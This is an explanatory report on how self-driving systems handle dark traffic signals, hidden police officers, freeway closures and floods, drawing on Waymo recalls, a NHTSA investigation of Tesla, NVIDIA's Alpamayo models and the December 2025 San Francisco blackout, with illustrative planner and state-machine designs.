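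Another option is to show the model rare cases more often during training. If one intersection approach in 10,000 has a dark signal, repeating each of those examples 100 times raises their share to about 1 percent. The examples then have much more influence on training, but they still come from the same few streets. If most of them came from one storm, the model might learn to respond to rain at night rather than to the dark signal.

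Repeating examples of dark signals also makes them more common in the training data than on the road. Engineers can correct a separate detector's probabilities for this, but an end-to-end driver may not have a probability they can adjust. It could then too often mistake a hidden red light for a dark signal. There is little published evidence on how well rebalancing works for signal faults.

A third remedy is to train the model on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a scene that differ only in the thing the model should respond to. One version might show a green signal and the other the same signal switched off. The car ahead looks the same in both, so the model can't use it to tell the two versions apart. This is close to the intervention that de Haan and colleagues recommend.

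Image editing could make such pairs. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) does something similar for the lights on other vehicles. A recording shows each vehicle with only some of its lights on, so the researchers trained an image editor that takes a picture of the vehicle and a map of which lamps should be lit. The editor can show a cruising car with its brake lights on, for example. The same approach could in principle switch off a traffic signal, but the paper doesn't test that.

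Traffic signals are harder to edit convincingly because everyone at the intersection responds to them. If a developer switches off a green light in a recording but leaves the traffic unchanged, cars still drive through as if it were green, so the scene looks more like a working signal that the camera can't read than a blackout. Training the model to treat that scene as an all-way stop could teach it to pull out in front of drivers who have a green light. To simulate a blackout, the developer would have to darken the other signals and change how everyone drives. The recording also doesn't show the right action for the edited scene, so the developer has to supply it from local law.

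Explicit outputs seem the best place to start, mainly because they make the other remedies easier to check. If a developer adds edited scenes and the model starts stopping at dark signals, the signal output can help show whether it recognises them or just stops more often in general.

### Drivers that reason in words

Some newer models describe the scene and explain a decision in words before they produce a path. This could help at a dark signal. A model that has read the widely published rule to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop might apply it without having seen a recording of that situation. The model would still have to recognise that the signal was dark, and to know whether it was in California or Germany, where the rules differ.

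*Nvidia CEO Unveils Self Driving Software at CES Amid Rising Competition*, a report from CES in January 2026, says that NVIDIA's Alpamayo models let a vehicle identify a malfunctioning traffic light, analyse the situation and choose a response. The newsletter Supercharged goes further, saying the model can handle signal outages at busy intersections without prior experience of them. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, gives the same example.

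The last two attribute only a more general explanation to Ali Kani, NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, who said that the model breaks problems into steps and reasons through the possibilities. The outage example is in the reporters' own words, and none of the three includes a test result for it. When NVIDIA announced the Alpamayo family, it said developers can adapt Alpamayo 1 into smaller models for vehicles or use it to build evaluation and labelling tools. Developers who adapt it for a vehicle would still have to test the resulting car at dark signals.

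The company's technical paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), explains how the system works. A model that handles images and text receives views from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a short reason for its next decision. A second component uses that reason and the scene to generate a path about six seconds long. The paper reports up to 12 percent better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In simulation, the car left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. The system ran in real time on a vehicle, with a delay of 99 milliseconds. None of these headline results is specific to signal outages.

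The training labels may not cover outages well either. For each clip, annotators choose at most one decision about speed from a fixed list, based on the first thing the car does after the key moment. At a dark signal in California, the driver has to stop and then yield, which are separate decisions on the list. The suggested traffic-light details include red, yellow and green, arrows, and whether something blocks the view, but not "off" or "flashing". Annotators can add other details, so some labels may still mention dark signals.

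A newer version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessor. The earlier version focused on the front cameras, and the new one adds side and rear views, according to Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. This should help at an all-way stop, where the car has to watch drivers on both sides. NVIDIA's release says the model also outputs high-level actions, including yielding, which an engineer could compare with the correct behaviour at a dark signal.

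### Whether the stated reason controls the action

A model could write "the signal is dark, so I will stop" and then stop for a different reason, such as the brake lights ahead. *Alpamayo-R1* partly addresses this by rewarding the model when its reason and its path agree, which improved their consistency by 37 percent. But agreement doesn't show that the reason caused the action, since both could come from the same shortcut. A better test would be to change the written reason, keep the images the same, and check whether the path changes. A second test would be to switch off the signal in the images and check whether the reason changes.

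Oh and Lee ran related experiments on five small open models with one to seven billion parameters. They trained each model on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed. Before choosing, one version of each model also had to reason about what would have prevented the accident.

The extra reasoning made the models more cautious. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct answers rose from 21.7 to 45.7 percent where the car should have stopped, but fell from 59.3 to 45.1 percent where it should have kept its speed. In videos with no accident, the model wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent without the reasoning. Further training with rewards didn't remove this bias.

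A model like this might do well on a test containing only dark signals because it stops more often everywhere. The test would also need matching scenes with green lights to show whether the model had learned about outages or was just running fewer dark signals at the expense of stopping wrongly at green lights.

To test whether the decisions depended on the cause of the accident, Oh and Lee removed different objects from the video frames before the collision. People changed their decisions mainly when the object that caused the accident was removed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the extra reasoning changed 52 percent of its decisions in that case, but it also changed 55 percent when an irrelevant object was removed and 52 percent when part of the background was. The other models were mostly as unselective. Maps of which image regions influenced the models' words also showed no clear focus on the cause.

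Other measurements suggest that the reasoning did influence the models' decisions, but the researchers found no sign that it made the models use the visual evidence better. In a separate test, they inserted text into ordinary driving videos. Harmless text made the model with extra reasoning choose to stop or slow down even more often than text about hazards did.

These findings are a reason for caution about written explanations in general, but they don't come from tests of Alpamayo. Oh and Lee say it is uncertain whether their findings apply to specialised models such as Alpamayo-R1, which is larger than most of the models they tested and had much more driving-specific training. They also cite CausalDriveBench, a benchmark on which driving models that answered causal questions more accurately didn't predict paths any better.

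For now, a driverless car's written explanation is useful mainly as a clue for engineers. If it reads "green light" at a dark signal, something has gone wrong. Even if it correctly reads "dark signal", engineers still have to check that the car would have behaved differently if the signal had been lit.

### The investigation of Tesla and red lights

On 9 October 2025, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), announced an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. Tesla has said that recent versions use end-to-end neural networks.

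Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a republished Xinhua report, gives the counts from when the investigation opened. NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Some owners also complained that the system misread signals or didn't stop completely for a red light.

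The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, and Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, an overview from 2 September 2026, also describes it as one. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA looks into whether there may be a safety defect, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The next stage, an engineering analysis, means the agency has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant.

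This case is separate from another NHTSA investigation of Tesla that has already reached the second stage. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes that stage, an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. The upgrade doesn't mean that NHTSA has reached any conclusion about red lights.

NHTSA considered the red-light reports serious enough to investigate, but they don't show how often the system runs red lights. Dividing 2.88 million vehicles by 58 reports gives about one report for every 50,000 vehicles. That isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how far the cars drove with the system on or how many violations nobody reported. In the low-visibility case, NHTSA said limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

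The cause is also unknown. The system could have misread the lamp, matched the wrong signal to the lane, or read the right signal but planned a bad path. It could also have learned a shortcut, such as following the car ahead. The owners' complaints suggest more than one fault, since a car that slows for a red light but doesn't fully stop has probably detected something. The published summaries don't describe the signals in the six crashes as dark or faulty, so these cases provide little direct evidence of how the system behaves in a blackout.

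Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but that alone doesn't explain why the car failed to stop or why the person supervising it didn't intervene.

To test for a shortcut, investigators would need the camera recordings and the exact software version from each crash. They could replay the approach with the car ahead removed, then with a different signal, and see which edit changed the planned path. If removing the car ahead made the system stop and changing the signal made no difference, that would be strong evidence that it had been following traffic instead of the signal.

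## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong manoeuvre

The published accounts of Tesla's red-light crashes don't show which part of the system failed. Waymo's 2026 recalls show more, because manufacturers must describe the defect to NHTSA when they recall vehicles in the United States. In one recall, cars failed to recognise freeway work zones or gave them too little weight. In another, a car obeyed an officer's order to stop but didn't retain it. In a third, a car detected deep water and kept driving.

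These short descriptions are Waymo's own conclusions about its software. Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so it carries out a recall by updating their software or limiting where they drive.

Waymo filed two recalls for the two problems it reported on 19 November, though Hogan's article treats them as one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists the closed-lane recall as 26E086000, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists the hand-signal recall as 26E087000. The filings omit the last three zeros.

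| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but might not stop | Response |
| 26E035 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones and drove at speed | Recognition, priority or both |
| 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recognition and response |
| 26E087 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer | Memory |

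### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The fullest account is in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The car recognised an officer's order to stop and came to a complete stop before the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the intersection ahead looked empty, the car moved off, although the officer hadn't released it, and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

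Waymo found that its software didn't fully maintain an officer's command while the officer was temporarily hidden from view. It linked no other collision to this fault. According to AutoSpies, the company began sending out updates in mid-September, four months after the crash. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company finished on 6 November.

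When the car moved, it couldn't see the officer, whose order still applied, or the vehicle it then hit. The intersection looked empty partly because the car couldn't see all of it. Better memory of the order would have kept the car at the line, and more caution about the hidden area might also have prevented the crash.

### What the car should keep, and for how long

A car that has stopped for an officer should record the order along with the lane or approach it covers, where the car has to wait, where the officer was standing and when the car last detected them. It also needs a description detailed enough to recognise the same officer again, since there may be several officers and a few bystanders at the intersection.

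The order should last until something cancels it. That is a different rule from the one perception software typically applies to objects, which it deletes after a short time without a detection so that false detections don't pile up and block the car. Suppose the software deletes a person after two seconds out of view, and a 12-metre bus crosses at 4 metres per second. The bus hides the officer for about three seconds. If the software stores the order as a property of the officer, it loses both together. (These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo hasn't published how its software stores hand signals.)

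If the software stores an officer's order to wait separately from the officer's position, it can lose track of the officer and still follow the order.

Only a few events should cancel the officer's order. The clearest is a wave plainly meant for the car's lane, from the same officer or a colleague who has taken over. The order also ends if the officer leaves, but the car can conclude that only when it has a clear view of the intersection and nobody is directing traffic. It should then return to the ordinary rules, which may still require it to wait.

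A car that an officer has stopped should stay stopped even if the intersection is empty, the light is green or the car in the next lane moves. Officers often clear an intersection before they let the next stream of traffic in, but the intersection is also empty at many other moments, so a gap doesn't show that the car has been released. The officer overrides the signal, and the car in the next lane may have had its own instruction.

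A self-driving car can safely keep obeying an officer's signal to stop after it loses sight of the officer, but it can't safely do the same with a signal to go. If an officer waves the car on and a lorry then hides the officer before the car has moved, the car should wait for a new wave, because the officer may have changed the instruction while out of view.

Under German rules, an officer's order stands while the officer keeps the same basic position. This supports the same conclusion, because a driver may see the gesture once and then nothing more. The rule doesn't settle what a driver should do when they can't see the officer's position.

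### A state machine for holding the stop

A *state machine* is a list of the conditions the software can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The one below keeps an officer's order in force while the car's view is blocked. The time limits are illustrative.

| State | What the car does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Follows signals, signs and priority rules | An officer orders a stop: go to "held, officer in view" |
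| Held, officer in view | Waits and keeps reading the officer's gestures | Something blocks the view: "held, officer hidden". The officer waves this lane on: "released". The officer leaves, or turns out not to be directing traffic: "checking" |
| Held, officer hidden | Waits, whatever the signal or traffic shows | The officer reappears: "held, officer in view". The view clears and nobody is there: "checking". After 20 seconds: ask for help and keep waiting |
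| Checking | Waits and searches the whole intersection | An officer is directing traffic: "held, officer in view". Nobody is directing traffic for 10 seconds in clear view: "ordinary control" |
| Released | Enters if its path is clear | The view goes before the car moves: "held, officer hidden". A new order to stop arrives before the line: "held, officer in view". The car has crossed: "ordinary control" |

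Now suppose a bus hides the officer five seconds after the car has stopped. The state changes to "held, officer hidden". At eight seconds the crossing traffic thins out and the intersection looks empty. The Waymo moved at roughly this point, but this car stays stopped because an empty intersection doesn't end that state. At eleven seconds the bus has gone, the officer's hand is still up, and the state returns to "held, officer in view".

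No event leads directly from "held, officer hidden" to a state in which the car may enter. An engineer can check this by reading the table, and a program can do the same for a much larger table. A planner that only scores possible paths cannot be checked this way, because a high enough score for making progress could outweigh the officer's order.

If the car holds the stop while a bus blocks its view of the officer, it will miss a wave to proceed and make a false stop. This will often be brief, since an officer who gets no response is likely to wave again. After a longer wait, the car can request remote assistance, but the staff see through the car's cameras, so the bus may be blocking their view too.

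Misread gestures are a more serious problem. If the software mistakes someone hailing a taxi for an officer for even half a second, a memory that never expires could keep the car waiting for a long time. The table therefore lets the car leave the hold when a clear view shows that the person isn't directing traffic. This rule doesn't help if the person disappears behind a van before the car gets a second look.

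The memory problem also affects end-to-end driving models. If a model receives only the last few seconds of video, it can follow an order from ten seconds ago only if some internal state has preserved it. A developer could run the state machine alongside the model to block any path that enters the intersection.

A car can also abandon a stop while it can still see what it stopped for. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. This suggests that the software may have given another goal priority over staying stopped, in which case a longer memory wouldn't have helped.

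### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

The failures behind the June recall happened before the cars had any instruction to retain. Waymo's account, in the July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 entries into closed areas on three days. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix into work zones that crews had planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a neighbouring lane.

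Waymo said that its cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, it said, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, didn't recognise the work zone, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes both cases as a failure to recognise closures and omits the possible prioritisation error.

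The two causes can produce exactly the same manoeuvre. Many planners give each possible path a cost and choose the cheapest. Suppose a car meets debris in its lane, and there is a gap in the cones beside it. Braking hard costs 40 points. Changing lanes costs 5, plus a penalty for entering a closed lane multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed. (Waymo hasn't published its planner in this detail, so the numbers are illustrative.)

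| Case | Penalty | Probability the lane is closed | Cost of the gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 500 | 99% | 500 | Brake |
| Wrong priority | 20 | 99% | 24.8 | Enter |
| Failed recognition | 500 | 5% | 30 | Enter |

With the wrong priority, the software calculates that the lane is almost certainly closed and enters anyway. In the last case, its priorities are right, but it gives too little weight to the cones as evidence of a closure. Both faults would look the same on video from outside the car, so an engineer would have to check the probabilities and penalties the system recorded to tell which was responsible. The "and/or" may mean that Waymo found instances of both.

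Ranking the planner's priorities works better than forbidding closed lanes altogether, because an empty closed lane might be the safest place to go if a lorry were about to hit the car from behind. The planner first rejects paths that are likely to hit someone, then rejects closed lanes if any other path remains, and considers delay and comfort only among the paths that are left. In the example above, the planner would choose hard braking despite the discomfort, provided the driver behind had room to stop.

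The ranking works only if the car recognises the closure, so the car also needs a way to respond when it only partly recognises one. Waymo's remedy improved recognition of work zones, raised their priority, and made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 20 metres from 35 mph, so slowing down on weak evidence leaves it better able to stop for a parked truck if the work zone is real.

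This part of the remedy matters because the defect involved cars both entering work zones and driving through them at speed. A car that misses a ramp sign should get further chances to correct itself as it passes cones, machinery and people in bright jackets. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in May a couple's Waymo accelerated through a freeway work zone while police followed it. According to the July filing, the new software also responds better to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a work zone, and Waymo made more remote assistance available there.

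The dates also show how a fleet repeats a mistake. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, when cars with the same software met closures in the same region, so they shouldn't count as independent failures. A report from the first car could also have warned the others, if that car had recognised its mistake.

### The closed lanes of October and November

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. After the Bay Area entries, it restricted freeway driving again. It started updating the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

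From 1 October to 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents, this time of cars entering closed freeway lanes. Tiền Phong reports that the lanes were closed with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. This category is wider than that of the June recall, which concerned construction zones. Software that recognises a work zone by its cones and signs may not recognise a lane closed by a parked patrol car.

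On 6 November, Waymo changed the conditions in which its cars could drive so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through sections that crews had marked off with cones (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). That brought the total to 11. Waymo imposed further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

Keeping self-driving cars away from road closures reduces how often they enter one, but it doesn't correct how they behave when they meet one. Suppose a fleet meets 100 closures a week and enters 2 percent of them. Avoiding 80 of those closures would reduce the expected entries from 2 to 0.4 a week, though a car that meets one of the other 20 would still have a 2 percent chance of entering it. This approach also depends on knowing where the closures are, and a lane that a patrol car blocks after a crash won't be in any schedule.

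The three entries show that cars could still reach some closures under the limits. The limits may still have had some effect, because all three entries happened on one day and the earlier ones in Phoenix and the Bay Area had also come in clusters.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson, quoted by Rivers, called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where there were workers and equipment. The department took this view even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 entries. On 18 November, the company also stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country.

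Recall 26E086, which Waymo filed the next day, covers both its fifth and sixth generations of driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The wider coverage means that Waymo considered both generations capable of entering a closed lane, not that a sixth-generation car had done so. Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]", which again combines a recognition error with a response error. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

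### A closure that moves

A Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break. In such a break, as Hogan describes it, one or more patrol cars usually join the freeway, turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This one had no cones and no lane marked as closed on a map. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

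A planner may treat a slow vehicle that keeps changing lanes as something to overtake. Each time the patrol car crosses to the left, the right-hand lanes appear empty. As at the intersection on 8 May, the road looks open although an officer's instruction still closes it.

The same kind of memory would help here. Once the car recognises a traffic break, it should store "stay behind the patrol car" as an order that covers every lane, including the shoulder. The order should end when the patrol car turns off its lights, leaves the freeway or waves traffic past, not when a gap opens. This works only if the car recognises the break, and Waymo hasn't said whether its car did.

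### Slowing down without stopping

In the flood recall, by contrast, the car recognised the danger. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed".

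Slowing down was a reasonable first step because it gave the car longer to examine the water. But if the car still hasn't determined how deep the water is by the last point where it can brake comfortably before the water's edge, it should stop.

The same day, Waymo applied an interim fix that left this behaviour unchanged but used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

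### What a planner does with "unknown"

When the traffic-light reading is "unknown", the planner also needs a deadline for getting a better one. If none arrives by then, it follows its default, which a developer may have chosen years earlier for a different reason.

Baidu's published planning code for Apollo has treated an unknown light much like a red one. It plans a stop at the line unless that would require braking harder than a set limit. With an illustrative limit of 4 metres per second squared, a car at 30 mph could stop within about 22 metres. It would therefore stop for an unknown reading that first appeared 30 metres from the line, but drive through if the reading first appeared at 15 metres.

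This makes sense when a light turns red just in front of the car, because an emergency stop might leave the car in the middle of the intersection. It is less suitable when the car hasn't managed to read the light at all, since the car should have slowed down while stopping was still easy.

Autoware's documentation has described two defaults for missing signal readings. The planner lets the car pass if it has never received a reading for the signal, but makes it stop if earlier readings have ceased. A reading of "unknown" also leads to a stop, because it isn't green. The first default is presumably convenient on roads or test tracks where nobody has set up signal recognition. But it means that a detector that fails before it has read the signal could let the car through, while one that fails a moment later could make it stop. Defaults can change between releases, so a developer has to check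 the version that the car runs.

A car that defaults to "stop" when it can't read a signal may wait at a dark signal until someone intervenes, while one that defaults to "go" may run a red light hidden by a branch. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet gets 1,000 unknown readings a day, and that the cars should go in 700 cases and wait in 300. Defaulting to "go" would then make cars go wrongly 300 times a day, and defaulting to "stop" would make them stop wrongly 700 times.

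If p is the probability that the car may go, "stop" has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × cost of a false go > p × cost of a false stop

With p at 0.7, stopping is the better choice if a false go is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false stop, which it surely is at a city intersection. If p were 0.999, a false go would have to be more than 999 times as bad. A default of "stop" is therefore easy to justify when "unknown" readings reflect real uncertainty about the light, but harder when a faulty detector reports "unknown" at nearly every green.

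The car can usually do better than either default if it slows down, gently enough for the drivers behind, and looks again. If a second look resolved 90 percent of the unknown readings correctly, 100 would remain. Stopping for all 100 would cause 70 false stops and no false goes.

Freeways need a different default because a car that stops in a live lane can be hit from behind by traffic moving at 65 mph. When a car can't determine whether the next lane is closed, it should normally slow down and stay in the lane it has identified as open.

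### Why the place of the failure matters

To compare these failures, an engineer needs to estimate how often each one leads to a crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to do this. It simulates a car that moves at random between eight states, defined by whether the car is in an intersection or between intersections, whether it's moving faster than 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), and whether it has to brake for a hazard.

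In the model, accidents can happen only in the four braking states. In these states, the car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard may cause an accident, although some resolve themselves, for example when the driver ahead speeds up again. The model classes an accident as serious if the car is moving fast and as minor if it's moving slowly. The same detection error can therefore be harmless, cause a dent or cause serious injury, depending on the state in which it occurs.

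The model's settings also differ by place. For a fast car between intersections, it takes an average of 0.8 seconds before an overlooked hazard causes an accident or the car detects it. The average is 1.6 seconds for a fast car in an intersection and 2.9 seconds for a slow one there. Taking an extra second to detect an obstacle would use up the whole average period in the first case but only about a third of it in the last.

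Exposure varies even more. In the traffic data behind the model, drivers started braking while still travelling fast 2,870 times between intersections, but only twice inside one. The first count is large enough to support an estimate, but two events are far too few to estimate how often fast drivers meet hazards inside an intersection.

Several of the assumptions limit how far the model applies to broken signals and closed lanes:

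- All hazards are of one type, and each requires braking of at least 2 metres per second squared.
- The severity threshold assumes collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. A road worker on foot could suffer serious injuries well below 34 mph.
- The movements come from human drivers on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h, so they include no freeway traffic at 65 mph. The times between changes of state follow an exponential distribution.
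- A hazard arises independently of whether the car recognises it.

The last assumption matters most here. In the hand-signal crash, the robotaxi was standing at the line. The model would classify this state as slow, in an intersection and not braking, and in the model no accident can begin from that state. The robotaxi created the danger by moving off, and the model has no transition for that. The model would also base severity on the robotaxi's speed, although the robotaxi had just started moving and the crossing vehicle may have been going much faster.

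Entering a closed lane breaks the same assumption, because hazards are more common there. A developer could extend the model with a separate "in a closed lane" state that has its own hazard rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one closed lane in ten has a worker or vehicle in the car's path, and that a car at freeway speed fails to avoid one in five of them. Each entry then has a 2 percent chance of a collision. At that rate, the chance of no collision in 11 independent entries is 0.98¹¹, or about 80 percent, so Waymo's clean record over its 11 entries is weak evidence that they were safe. If the car slowed down as soon as it suspected a closure and then failed to avoid only one obstacle in a hundred, the risk per entry would fall to 0.1 percent, even if it were no better at recognising closed lanes.

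## Falling back, asking for help, and outages that hit a whole fleet

Slowing down gives a car more time to read a signal, but it may still reach the stop line without having determined whether the signal is dark. In California, it then has four options: proceed under the legal default, request help from remote staff, pull over, or stop in its lane.

### Four options for an unsure car

| Option | What the car needs | Main cost |
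|---|---|---|
| Proceed as at an all-way stop | Good evidence that the signal is dark, and a view of the cross traffic | A false go if the signal is working |
| Ask remote staff | A connection and a free member of staff | Delay, and some risk of bad advice |
| Pull over | Free kerb space within reach | The trip stops, and a large fleet may run out of kerb |
| Stop in lane | Nothing | Blocks everyone behind, including ambulances and fire engines |

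Asking for help causes little delay if the car asks early. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph sends its question 100 metres before the stop line and brakes over the last 30 metres. It stops about ten seconds after asking, and an answer that arrives before then causes no delay. The car may also get a better view in the meantime and no longer need the answer. Waymo told a US senator that its driving system resolves most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*.

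Pulling over works well for one car but less well for hundreds. If each car needs 6 metres of kerb, 800 cars need almost 5 kilometres, in a city where most of the kerb is already full. A car third in line at a blocked intersection can't reach the kerb.

When its other options fail, a self-driving car can still stop in its lane. California's regulations use the term *minimal risk condition* for the low-risk state that a car falls back to when its driving system fails. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that a car in this condition has ideally pulled over out of traffic, but sometimes it has stopped in an active travel lane.

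In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's standard definition of a safe state to set a minimum for what counts as one. On the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 car reaches a safe state by itself, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote staff when a human driver wouldn't pause.

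A car that asks for help also needs a deadline after which it tries something else. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars often do this, typically by pulling over if they can't reach remote staff in time. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars wait at a dark signal until staff deal with their requests. Waiting is cautious when staff answer within seconds, but a car left waiting for ten minutes blocks the road.

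### When remote staff are wrong

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff don't watch the cars continuously and that a car can reject their advice. Only a US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Wrong advice from remote staff can still lead a car to drive on after it has correctly stopped. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were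 still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The senator is Edward Markey of Massachusetts, whose staff questioned seven companies about their remote operations. Their report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff also ask whether the agent held a US driving licence, since Waymo requires only a local licence from its workers in the Philippines. But the safety board says this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the error.

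In an earlier, less well documented case, a remote worker reportedly sent a Waymo through a red light in San Francisco in January 2024. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces Waymo's account to the federal regulator. The car stopped at an intersection, then moved off while its light was still red. It detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries. The account doesn't mention remote staff, so it can't confirm that a remote worker sent the car forward.

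A safer design would always let staff tell a car to keep waiting, but would require support from the car's own sensors or a second person before releasing it from a red light or a stop arm. For illustration, if each person wrongly released a car once in 100 cases and their errors were independent, both would make that mistake in the same case once in 10,000. Using a second person would roughly double the staff time for those requests, which matters when thousands of them arrive together.

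### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation owned by the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the number of affected customers at over 130,000.

Some traffic signals were out by noon. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first few hours. At about 3 PM, the company began calling some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At 4 PM, its press team told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars were still serving the city, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a Chronicle report reprinted by Mass Transit.

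At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections with unlit signals while they waited. The sun sets in San Francisco just before 5 PM in late December, and unlit signals are harder to see after dark, but Waymo hasn't said whether darkness played a part.

At 5:46 PM the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and sped up parking the cars or bringing them back. But the cars still had to cross the same dark intersections to reach a depot, and the mayor kept sending locations of blocked streets. At 8:24 PM the chief executive replied that all those locations were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

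Service resumed the next day except where the power was still off. Between noon and 11 PM on the Saturday, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area.

### What the 1,593 stops measure

Waymo's filing also reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that area during the same 11 hours. Some accounts have mistaken this for the number of cars. After a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled. Only 829 were in the area, so they averaged nearly two stops each. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages from the same hearing.

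The California Public Utilities Commission defines a *stoppage event* as a stop that lasts longer than a set time and in which the car can't proceed without outside assistance. This assistance includes advice from remote staff and a person coming to move the car. Companies have to report details of each stop that lasts two minutes or more, and fleet-wide figures for stops of 30 seconds or more.

Timing starts when the car first stops, even if that stop was routine. A car that stands behind a bus for 100 seconds and then waits 25 seconds for remote advice therefore counts as stopped for over two minutes. A car that waits 110 seconds for an answer at a dark signal and then drives on isn't among the 1,593.

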